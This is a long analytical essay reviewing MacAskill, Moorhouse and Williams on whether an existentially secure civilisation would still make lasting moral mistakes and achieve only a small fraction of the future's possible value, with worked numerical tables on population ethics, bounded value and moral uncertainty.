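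Self-interest also does less to prevent these mistakes than to prevent extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. He sees little comparable desire to ensure that people thousands of years from now avoid subtle moral mistakes. This contrast is plausible even without the dollar figure, which extrapolates from the value that the US government places on a single life. Participants in Tremlett's discussion doubted that this value could be extrapolated so far.

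MacAskill inferred that existential risk can be high only if many people fail badly at pursuing their own interests. Two commenters, David Mathers and Rohin Shah, replied that a group can fail even when most of its members act rationally. For instance, a company that refuses to build unsafe AI rarely stops others from building it. If rivals can jointly fail to prevent something they all fear, they are even more likely to fail when most of them hardly care about the outcome.

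### What past societies got wrong

Williams argues that nearly every known society has committed a moral catastrophe, often with a clear conscience. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Crusaders and inquisitors killed and tortured in the name of a God they called good and just.

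Williams infers that modern Western societies probably have blind spots of their own. He adds that a generation free of serious moral errors would probably have parents who had made very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Whether this applies to a safe society depends on why people did these things. If they acted from poverty or fear, safety and wealth might be enough to stop them. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the wrongs arose from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources. They add that the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. They use "moral catastrophe" to mean a large enough loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame. This definition fits the question about the long-run future better than Williams's does.

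Neither work makes a detailed historical case. Williams admits that he is not a historian and his view of what wrongdoers believed is largely an impression. Slave owners also profited from the belief that slavery was right, so their belief is hard to separate from their self-interest. Factory farming is better evidence that a safe society can make serious moral mistakes, because rich countries at peace could afford to stop it. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of animals live in misery each year, and think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

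The historical examples are better evidence that serious errors are common than that they last. People today can list slavery and crucifixion as errors because later generations recognised them as wrong. An error that nobody ever recognised could not appear on the list, so we can't learn from history what share of errors become permanent.

Williams also gives an argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose people are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as the high rate of imprisonment, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks 46% is too high, because a full list would be much longer and some practices would have more than a 5% chance of being catastrophically wrong.

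The 46% chance of avoiding all the errors assumes that they are independent. If no two of them could occur together, the chance would be only 25%. If they all came from a single failure of judgement, it could be as high as 95%. A civilisation that reasons well about one moral question may well do so about others, so the true chance could be considerably higher than 46%.

For the long-run future, the important number is the chance that an error both happens and lasts. The table assumes independence.

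| Chance that each error happens and lasts | Chance of avoiding all of 15 | Chance of avoiding all of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 68% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 97% |

A society can't avoid serious mistakes by always taking the cautious option, because on many issues it can err in either direction. Williams points out that a country may fight too many foreign wars and shed blood without justification, or fight too few and abandon people to tyrants. Doing as little as possible wouldn't work either, because people who lived that way would fail in any duty they had to help others and would learn nothing that might improve their children's behaviour.

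Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people recognise their errors sooner, and more flexibility, so that they can correct them. Legislators could write laws that expire unless a later legislature renews them, and governments could save money to compensate people they turn out to have wronged. A society with thousands of safe years could do all this, which would make its errors less likely to last. He accepts that extreme measures to speed up progress might themselves be wrong.

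### Mistakes that would leave people content

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world could still contain grave mistakes that its inhabitants would not notice.

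A safe society could still be wrong about how many people there should be. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 people with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 each or 10 people with 40 each. The larger population is better on the total view, by 1,000 to 400, but the smaller one is better with a critical level of 8, by 320 to 200.

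The length of lives can matter as much as their number. A safe society might create a trillion digital beings that each perform one task and then shut down, after a short, happy life worth 5. The total view puts their combined value at five trillion. A view with a critical level of 8, which subtracts 8 from the value of each life before adding them up, counts the same beings as a loss of three trillion. A society could instead make the mistake of creating very long lives. If the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, one person who lives for 10,000 years has a life worth 100, while 100 people who each live for a century have lives worth 1,000 in total.

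A safe society has time to think about these questions and can keep its population small while it does, because growing later would be much easier than shrinking a huge population of long-lived beings. But a small society may never recognise that it is too small. If growth wouldn't make existing people better off, they have no complaint that would prompt them to look for a mistake. On the total view, the likely avoidable mistake is that people put off growing and never reconsider.

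A safe society could still mistreat digital beings. If people own them like other software, the beings might suffer, or they might be content but far worse off than they could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that owning a being with moral standing may be wrong even if it enjoys its work, and that shutting it down may amount to killing it. People might overlook these problems because it suits them to think of digital beings as mere tools, and AI advisers with biased training could reinforce that view.

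Giving digital beings full voting rights could also be a mistake, because their numbers could grow very fast. If a million digital voters doubled in number every year, they would outnumber ten billion human voters within 14 years. On moral views that give human values special importance, the result could be the loss of almost everything worthwhile, though on other views there would be no loss. One commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that many people would call a world of happy digital beings flourishing, even if those beings outnumbered humans and took power from them.

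Waiting is straightforward only before such beings exist, because afterwards a society continues to own them while it deliberates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that, by default, rapid progress in AI would leave no time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error on such questions. A mistake made in that rush would be forced, but if the society later became secure and left the mistake in place, that would be an unforced error. Although a society can't bring back beings that have died, too few rights may be easier to correct than too many, because it can free the beings it owns but may be unable to take votes away from a majority.

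Mistakes about wellbeing would be especially hard to detect. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists in good experiences, in getting what they want, or partly in objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories mostly have the same practical implications today, because education, money and better health improve people's lives on all of them. Their implications would diverge in a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind. It might create "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. If objective goods matter, that future has lost almost all of its potential value. But a world of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss, if experience is all that matters.

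People could safely delay creating such minds, so a mistake here would pass the tests of time and option. But it could also remove the evidence that it was a mistake. Beings in constant bliss have no reason to complain, and people who engineer their own preferences may be fully satisfied with mediocre lives. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagined people turning the whole universe into matter that produces only happiness, which would leave nobody able to realise it if this were a mistake.

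Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs, and its people would never learn what they were missing. A future of nearly identical excellent lives might lose almost all its value if variety matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they argue that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

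### Errors that nobody could have recognised

Some mistakes might be impossible to recognise at the time. Williams gives the far-fetched example that each human brain contains two minds, one in each half, with one giving orders and the other obeying. If so, the United States would contain some 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. He thinks that not noticing them might only partly excuse people, whereas some philosophers hold that innocent ignorance excuses people completely. This disagreement about blame doesn't affect how much value would be lost, so an unrecognisable error counts as much as a recognisable one against the claim that a safe civilisation will do well.

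Whether people can recognise a mistake also depends on how long they wait. Another comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares moral reflection to finding the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long. Someone might quickly find the factors 2 and 7, search for another century without success, and then get a hint that lets them confirm another factor immediately. Suppose people settle the galaxy in year 100, following a plan that they could have refuted with an argument discovered in year 5,000. Nobody could have recognised the mistake in year 100, but the mistake was still unforced because they could have waited.

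A second commenter objected that a number has the same factors however anyone looks for them, whereas in ethics there may be no right answer apart from the process of reflection. This affects whether there could be moral errors that nobody could ever recognise. MacAskill suggests that readers who reject objective moral truth can take "correct" ethics to mean what they would think after ideal reflection. By that definition, ideal reflection could not miss a moral error. Williams assumes that moral truth is objective, so people could reflect as well as anyone could and still be wrong.

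People who wait for arguments that nobody has thought of yet also have to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose each further thousand years has a 1% chance of revealing a mistake that would lose 10% of the future's value. Waiting a thousand years then gains 0.1% on average, which is over 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach, so a perfectly safe society should keep waiting. If the remaining existential risk is one in a million per year, waiting a thousand years also loses about 0.1% on average, and the society might as well act. In practice nobody would know the chance that an important argument was still missing, and people who always assumed there was one would never act. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing or paranoid, and stifle the openness that moral progress needs.

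The guarantee that a safe and careful civilisation will make no unforced errors is informative only if "careful" refers to things people can check beforehand, such as a long delay before any irreversible step, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and protection for dissenters. If the word means only that people make no unforced errors, the guarantee is true by definition. If these safeguards cut the chance of each of Williams's 15 errors from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of avoiding them all would rise from 46% to 93%, but no society has kept them for long enough to show whether they work that well.

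The same distinction applies to viatopia. A society in that state has good prospects by definition. MacAskill suggests that it plausibly also has very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. People could check whether their society has these four features, but a society with all four might still be heading for a mediocre future.

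## How much value a safe future could still lack

MacAskill thinks a safe society would probably still fail to achieve most of the value it could have. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he estimated that humanity has a more than 80% chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, but that if it does, the expected value of the future is less than 10% of that of the best feasible future.

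### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill calls these two quantities Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). They play much the same roles as P and K earlier, so the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

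The table shows what happens when the risk is already low, with S at 99%.

| Flourishing | Expected value | Gain from removing the last 1% of risk | Gain from perfecting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.5 points | 49.5 points |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | 89.1 points |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |

The model comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell. It counts only the risk up to 2100. They began with three factors: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of then surviving for something like a billion years, and the value of the future if humanity does both (F). They left out the second factor because they assumed that nobody today can change it, so it reduces the value of every option by the same proportion. This is reasonable for comparing options,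 but it overstates the expected value. If humanity has an 80% chance of reaching 2100 and then a 50% chance of lasting, an F of 10% gives an expected value of 4%, while the model gives 8%. The omitted factor is close to 1 only for a civilisation with existential security.

A commenter on MacAskill's launch essay argued that a secure world would also be more likely to flourish, because becoming secure takes so much coordination. An example from MacAskill and Trammell gives this some support. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If people avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run, so its expected F is only 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell concluded that preventing catastrophes tends to save disappointing worlds. But a world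 whose risk was low from the start has an F of 19%, almost twice the average of 10%. In this example, low risk is good evidence of a better future, though even the well-run world loses about four fifths of the possible value.

The numbers in that example are invented, and safety and quality could be related in the opposite way. Another commenter pointed out that competition between companies and countries has caused much of humanity's progress as well as much of its danger, so a world under a single power might be safer but worse.

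The split between S and F also depends on what counts as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as having survived unless something has practically guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent tyranny worth 5% therefore counts as survival with poor flourishing, although Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe. A commenter discussing *Against Maxipok*, a forum post based on *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggested that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and so would be existential catastrophes. Classifying them that way would lower S and raise F but, as before, would hardly change the total loss.

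Both inputs are judgements, but S is better supported. MacAskill cites forecasts that put the risk of extinction this century at about 1% to 4%, and Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk. Nobody has comparable forecasts of F. MacAskill and Trammell consider anything from 1% to 50% reasonable for F, and their case for a low figure depends on arguments about ethics.

### Measuring a future by gambles

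In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing a guarantee of that future with a gamble between a best feasible future and near-term extinction. The future's value is the probability of the best feasible future at which the two are equally good. A future worth 10% of the best feasible one, for example, is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 50% on this scale, and "near-best" if it is worth at least 90%.

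A best feasible future here means a future as good as the top one in 10,000, according to a probability distribution much better informed than anyone's today. The method works only for moral views that can consistently rank any two prospects, so it gives no number for a view on which some futures are incomparable. It also compares only how good prospects are, so someone can think a gamble with everyone's survival is better in expectation and still think it wrong to take.

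On this definition, low values are hard to believe. If a future is worth 10% as much as the best feasible one, then getting it for certain is worse than a gamble with an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They also see nothing special about the two thresholds, since going from 10% to 20% adds as much value as going from 45% to 55%.

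### Common-sense utopia

The common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy and free people live in peace, is a good test of these intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that people should be able to live whatever lives they want, and that wealth and freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. If this view is right, a safe society needs only to become rich and stay free to achieve such a future.

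*Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is better than a 0.1% chance of any other future, however good, with extinction otherwise. This seems to support the view that common-sense utopia has much of the value of the best possible future, but strictly, the intuition shows only that this utopia has more than 0.1% of that value. To show that it has at least 50%, one would also have to reject a 50% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Many people would reject that gamble, but perhaps because they think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, and not because they have compared the two futures.

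Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another reason to distrust the intuition. People often believe that one more achievement would make their lives nearly ideal, then want something else once they have it. Medieval people told stories about Cockaigne, a land of plenty where everyone stayed young. MacAskill thinks medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, yet they are very far from perfect. Similarly, people who reached common-sense utopia might see how much better things could be.

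This argument is weaker than it looks because adaptation can distort judgement in either direction. People who get used to a wonderful life may underrate it, in which case the earlier generation's estimate was more accurate.

### Do the factors multiply?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and scale, so a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. If five factors are each at 80% of their ideal level, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the product to reach 50%, each factor has to be at about 87%, and for 90%, about 98%.

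In one toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. One future in four scores above 0.034, but only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If we treat that one-in-a-thousand future as the best feasible, the average future is worth about 6.5% as much, and only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great, meaning worth more than half as much.

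These results depend heavily on the factors being independent and random. If all five always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 17% of the best, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. A careful society would also presumably do better than chance. If every factor fell between 0.9 and 1, the average future would be worth about 77% of the best.

The results depend even more on whether the factors really multiply. The table compares the product with two other simple rules.

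| Level of the five factors | Product | Average | Weakest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 33% | 80% | 80% |
| Four at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Four at 80%, one at 10% | 4% | 66% | 10% |

On the total view, scale and average wellbeing multiply, because total wellbeing is the number of beings times their average wellbeing. To argue that the other factors multiply too, Moorhouse and MacAskill rely mostly on analogies. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many separate factors multiplied to produce it. And someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the people with the best lives.

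The example of depression is persuasive, but it fits the weakest-factor rule just as well, and under that rule a future that scores 80% on every factor is worth 80%. The distribution of wealth is weaker evidence because wealth is valuable only for what people can do with it.

Many flaws would also affect only part of civilisation. If a tenth of all settlements make a ruinous mistake, the loss is closer to a tenth of the future's value than to all of it. Some of the factors also come from rival moral theories. For example, variety matters in itself on some theories, but not if pleasure is the only thing that matters. Only the factors recognised by the correct theory count, so multiplying all the proposed factors together exaggerates the likely loss.

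*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the same forum, extends the model to hundreds of factors and suggests that the average future could then be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ as much as a near-best one. In the toy model, 66 factors are enough to bring the average score that low. But the best feasible future would also score very low, because hardly any future would do well on all 66. The top one in 10,000 would score about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the average future would be worth roughly 0.3% of that. This is still a huge loss, but far smaller than a factor of 10²⁰.

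### Views on which more is always better

The share of possible value that a future achieves also depends on how value grows with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few likely futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many.

On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would therefore achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because the reachable universe contains some 20 billion galaxies. Common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system out of about 10²², would achieve even less. Full existential security would hardly increase that share if its people never settled other star systems.

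A civilisation that filled the universe would also have to use its resources well. Linear views add up the value of separate regions, so if one way of using matter and energy produces the most value per unit, the best future uses it wherever possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most other uses would probably produce far less. A utilitarian who cared mainly about the chance of creating infinite value might avoid this conclusion, because people would try the methods most likely to work first, and extra resources would soon add less to that chance. But futures devoted to that purpose would also be a small share of the possible ones.

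The main objection to linear views is that they seem fanatical. A linear view rates a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, as almost 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many philosophers see such results as a reason to think value has an upper limit.

### Views on which value has an upper limit

If value has an upper limit and common-sense utopia is close to it, a safe society doesn't need to settle the universe or find the perfect use for every star to reach a near-best future. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as the most plausible defence of the idea that such a future is easy to reach.

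If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the view may be linear in practice. The universe beyond what we can observe is probably enormous and may contain a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a little to the total, and a curve that flattens out over a long distance looks straight over a short one. Suppose the value of the universe is W/(W + c), where W is total wellbeing, and both W and c are a million times the most that humanity could add. Half of humanity's largest possible contribution then produces 50.00001% of the value that the full contribution would, compared with 50% on a linear view. Such a limit also makes what people should do today depend on how well distant aliens and ancient societies have fared, which seems absurd.

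An easygoing view therefore has to limit the value of humanity's own contribution. It then needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods in the *Better Futures* series. Counting separately applies the limit to the total good and to the total bad, then subtracts the limited bad from the limited good. Counting jointly subtracts the total bad from the total good first, then applies the limit to the result.

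Suppose we measure good and bad in units of one star system's worth, so that common-sense utopia is one unit of good. Suppose x units of good achieve x/(x + 1) of the maximum value, and bad things take away value at the same rate.

| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good, no bad | 50% | 50% |
| 10²² good, 1 bad | 50% | almost 100% |
| 10²² good, 2 bad | 33% | almost 100% |
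| 10²² good, 10²¹ bad | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 10²¹ bad and one more unit of good than bad | almost 0% | 50% |

If goods and bads are counted separately, two bad star systems among 10²² are enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The same share of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be less than a thousandth of a cent. The view then requires a civilisation almost completely free of suffering, though it no longer requires enormous scale.

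Joint counting is much more forgiving, but under it, adding a single common-sense utopia to 10²¹ star systems of perfectly balanced joy and misery raises the value from zero to 50% (last row of the table). Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much. They conclude that easygoing views exist but occupy a narrow and rather implausible range. Their survey is good evidence that an upper limit doesn't by itself make a view easygoing. It is weaker evidence about how likely the easygoing views are, because counting the kinds of view that aren't easygoing doesn't measure how plausible the remaining kind is.

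*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", a future where the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in constant agony. Suppose people facing this future could use a technology that might painlessly end civilisation first, but would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. That threshold seems roughly right, which suggests that badness has no limit even if goodness does.

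But if goodness has a limit close to common-sense utopia and badness has none, a hell across all 10²² star systems would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of more than one in 10²² of such a hell would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Even a civilisation with a total existential risk of 1% might be nowhere near safe enough, since some of that 1% could be the risk of a hell. MacAskill and his co-author treat this as a serious problem for bounded views. People who want to accept an upper limit because it makes a good future easy to reach may have to conclude that humanity's survival is undesirable.

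### How far the best uses of resources exceed the rest

*Beyond Existential Risk* defines "extremity of the best" as the claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value than almost any other likely use. More exactly, the likely uses with positive value that don't come close to the best average less than a thousandth of the average value of the best ones. If this is true, a civilisation that doesn't deliberately produce the most valuable thing will produce almost no value compared with one that does.

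The claim should be judged by what future people are likely to do. That almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is therefore a bad argument for it. Almost all possible arrangements also fail to be working cars, but General Motors is still likely to make one.

Some personal reports support the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. But Russell and Dostoevsky may have been exaggerating, and a ratio of two is far below a thousand.

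Other evidence suggests that the range is narrower. People's perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in light intensity adds about the same amount to how bright the light seems. Some research suggests that pleasure works similarly, but this may be true only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

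Another test is to choose between ten years of life as good as your best experiences so far and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years. If the ten good years seem better, you value the best possible experience at less than about a thousand times your own best.

That intuition may only reflect the limits of human experience. Evolution made intense pain easier to produce than intense joy, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing in minutes, while nothing can improve them as much so quickly. Differently designed minds might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. The claim is even harder to assess if value includes more than experience. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

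*Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about the claim, which is reasonable. But even if the claim is false, a mostly-great future can be hard to reach. On a linear view, a civilisation that uses all its resources 40% as efficiently as possible achieves 40% of the possible value, which is below the 50% threshold. To reach 50%, it would have to switch about 17% of its resources to the best use. If ordinary uses were only a thousandth as good as the best, it would have to switch almost half.

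The future's value could therefore fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on how groups divide the resources. If ordinary uses are worth almost nothing, and groups that pursue the best use control 30% of the universe, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this as one of its main arguments against Dichotomy, the thesis that likely futures fall close to one extreme or the other.

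### When nobody knows which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three versions of utilitarianism to illustrate the problem: one with no limits on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both upper and lower limits. In their example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.01% on the unlimited view and 80% on each of the others. Someone who finds all three equally plausible can take the average, about 53%, and conclude that common-sense utopia just barely counts as mostly great.

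This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this gap depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, people should have responded by giving the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about familiar things, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unlimited view more influence, which lowers the estimated value of common-sense utopia.

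The choice between methods can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

| View | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 5% | 60% |
| Limits in both directions | 77% | 60% |
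| Upper limit only | 77% | about −100,000% |

The cautious plan avoids extinction 95% of the time and nearly always makes people happy, but on the unlimited view it achieves only 5% of what was possible.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also gives a reason to be wary of methods that favour views with high stakes. If a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones can outweigh a more likely view on which they are ten times better, then a view on which they are a hundred thousand times better can outweigh both, and so on without end. No method for making these comparisons is widely accepted, so a confident estimate of F, whether 1% or 90%, is premature.

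### Whether a small fraction is such a loss

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that low percentages can make a good future sound barren. All the joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would be real. Suppose the world today is worth 1 unit, common-sense utopia 1,000 and the best feasible future 100 million. Common-sense utopia is then worth only 0.001% of the best feasible future, but a thousand times as much as the present.

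Someone could grant that a safe future would lack most of the value it could have had, but question how much that matters. On a person-affecting view, it may matter very little, and a happy and secure world might already seem close to ideal. On the total view, a missing happy life counts as much as any other lost good.

Moorhouse also described views on which scale matters less. People might consider the future great if their own part of the universe is as they want it and nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. Or they might care about things that require little sacrifice from others, such as keeping one planet wild. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they look, but "not totally doomed". They are probably closer to what most people believe than any linear view. But even on these views, a great future requires the rest of civilisation to avoid doing anything terrible, which existential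 security doesn't guarantee.

A reader in the same discussion accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether people should aim for one. He compared society to a ship and suggested improving it so that it reliably reaches better waters, even if it never finds the ideal island. This may be sensible, since people who aim for a very specific future could easily miss it and end up with something worse. But accepting this advice means giving up the claim that a safe civilisation will almost certainly realise most of the value it could.

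### Secure futures that are worse than extinction

The Surviving and Flourishing model assumes that F is positive. If F were −5%, raising S from 80% to 99% would lower the expected value from −4% to almost −5%.

A permanent hell imposed on unwilling people would be an existential catastrophe, so a secure civilisation is unlikely to suffer one. But a free and peaceful society could still create vast numbers of suffering beings and ignore them. Commenters on MacAskill's essay gave the examples of wild animals and of digital minds that people create to use. MacAskill agreed that survival could turn out to be bad. He expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population, because the sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital beings could use far more of it than wild animals could. On that reasoning, the sign of F depends mostly on how digital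 beings fare.

The value of a safe future also depends on how much weight suffering has relative to happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should have about four to ten times as much weight as comparable happiness. The table shows the value of a future that uses some of its resources to produce suffering and the rest in the best possible way, assuming that a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness.

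| Share of resources producing suffering | Equal weight | Suffering counts 4 times | Suffering counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 5% | 90% | 75% | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | −10% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | −120% |

If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a civilisation that does everything else perfectly is no longer mostly great when 5% of its resources produce suffering, and is worse than extinction when 10% do.

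*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the product model for leaving out futures with negative value, since multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result. If one factor could be negative, increasing the scale of a bad future would make it worse. For example, if average wellbeing is −20%, a civilisation at 10% of full scale is worth −2%, and one at 90% is worth −18%. Allowing two factors to be negative would make no sense, because their product would be positive.

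In reply to a similar criticism, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused on improving good ones, not because they thought negative futures were very unlikely. That is a fair way to limit an essay, but their case for a low F therefore leaves out the futures that could lower F the most.

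## Whether people with time to think would find and choose a good future

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, makes this comparison and asks whether future people would aim at a mostly-great future and reach it. If so, a safe civilisation could do very well even though most possible futures are poor.

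The most hopeful answer is that most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good, and would want to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. People have to want whatever is best, even if it turns out to be unexpected. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even if they learned that something else mattered more doesn't have this motivation. If only a narrow range of futures is good, that person's cause would be the best one only by coincidence.

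*Beyond Existential Risk* compares the strongest version of this idea to the region around a planet where gravity captures any object that enters it. If the best societies have a similarly wide "basin of attraction", any decent civilisation will end up close to the best, as Bostrom suggested in 2013.

An immortal dictator of the whole world is a good test of this view, because no voter or rival would push the dictator towards the good. The dictator might discover what is good and not care. A dictator who expected moral arguments to persuade them could refuse to hear the arguments, or irrevocably commit the world's resources to some other purpose first. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future.

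### What moral agreement so far can show

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It can therefore seem that humanity's moral views have nearly converged.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, so people can agree that they are worth having without agreeing on what to use them for. Once everyone has these goods, the remaining choices will be about the aims themselves, and the best life under one theory of wellbeing will then be very different from the best life under another.

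Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890, after the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. In a secure world where nobody feared conquest, people might face less of this pressure, so their values could move further apart.

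Longer reflection might also move people's views further apart. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart on average.

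However, this model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the same answer, which optimists deny. If each step also moved every view 1% closer to the correct one, views would never be further apart, on average, than after about 50 steps without this pull, however long people reflected. The model shows how views could diverge, but it gives no reason to think that the pull is absent.

Past moral progress is better evidence of a pull. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed greatly over the last few centuries, and surveys find that countries tend to become more secular and individualistic as they industrialise. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest three causes that would give no reason to expect further improvement:

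- Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, and a different winner of the Second World War or the Cold War might have spread others.
- They may suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage when human labour no longer has economic value.
- Countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely.

Even the trend is uncertain. A 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite but have not vetted, found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Whether the changes count as progress also depends on one's moral view. A total utilitarian might regret that families became smaller, because if American women had kept having at least four children each on average, over a billion people would now live in the United States.

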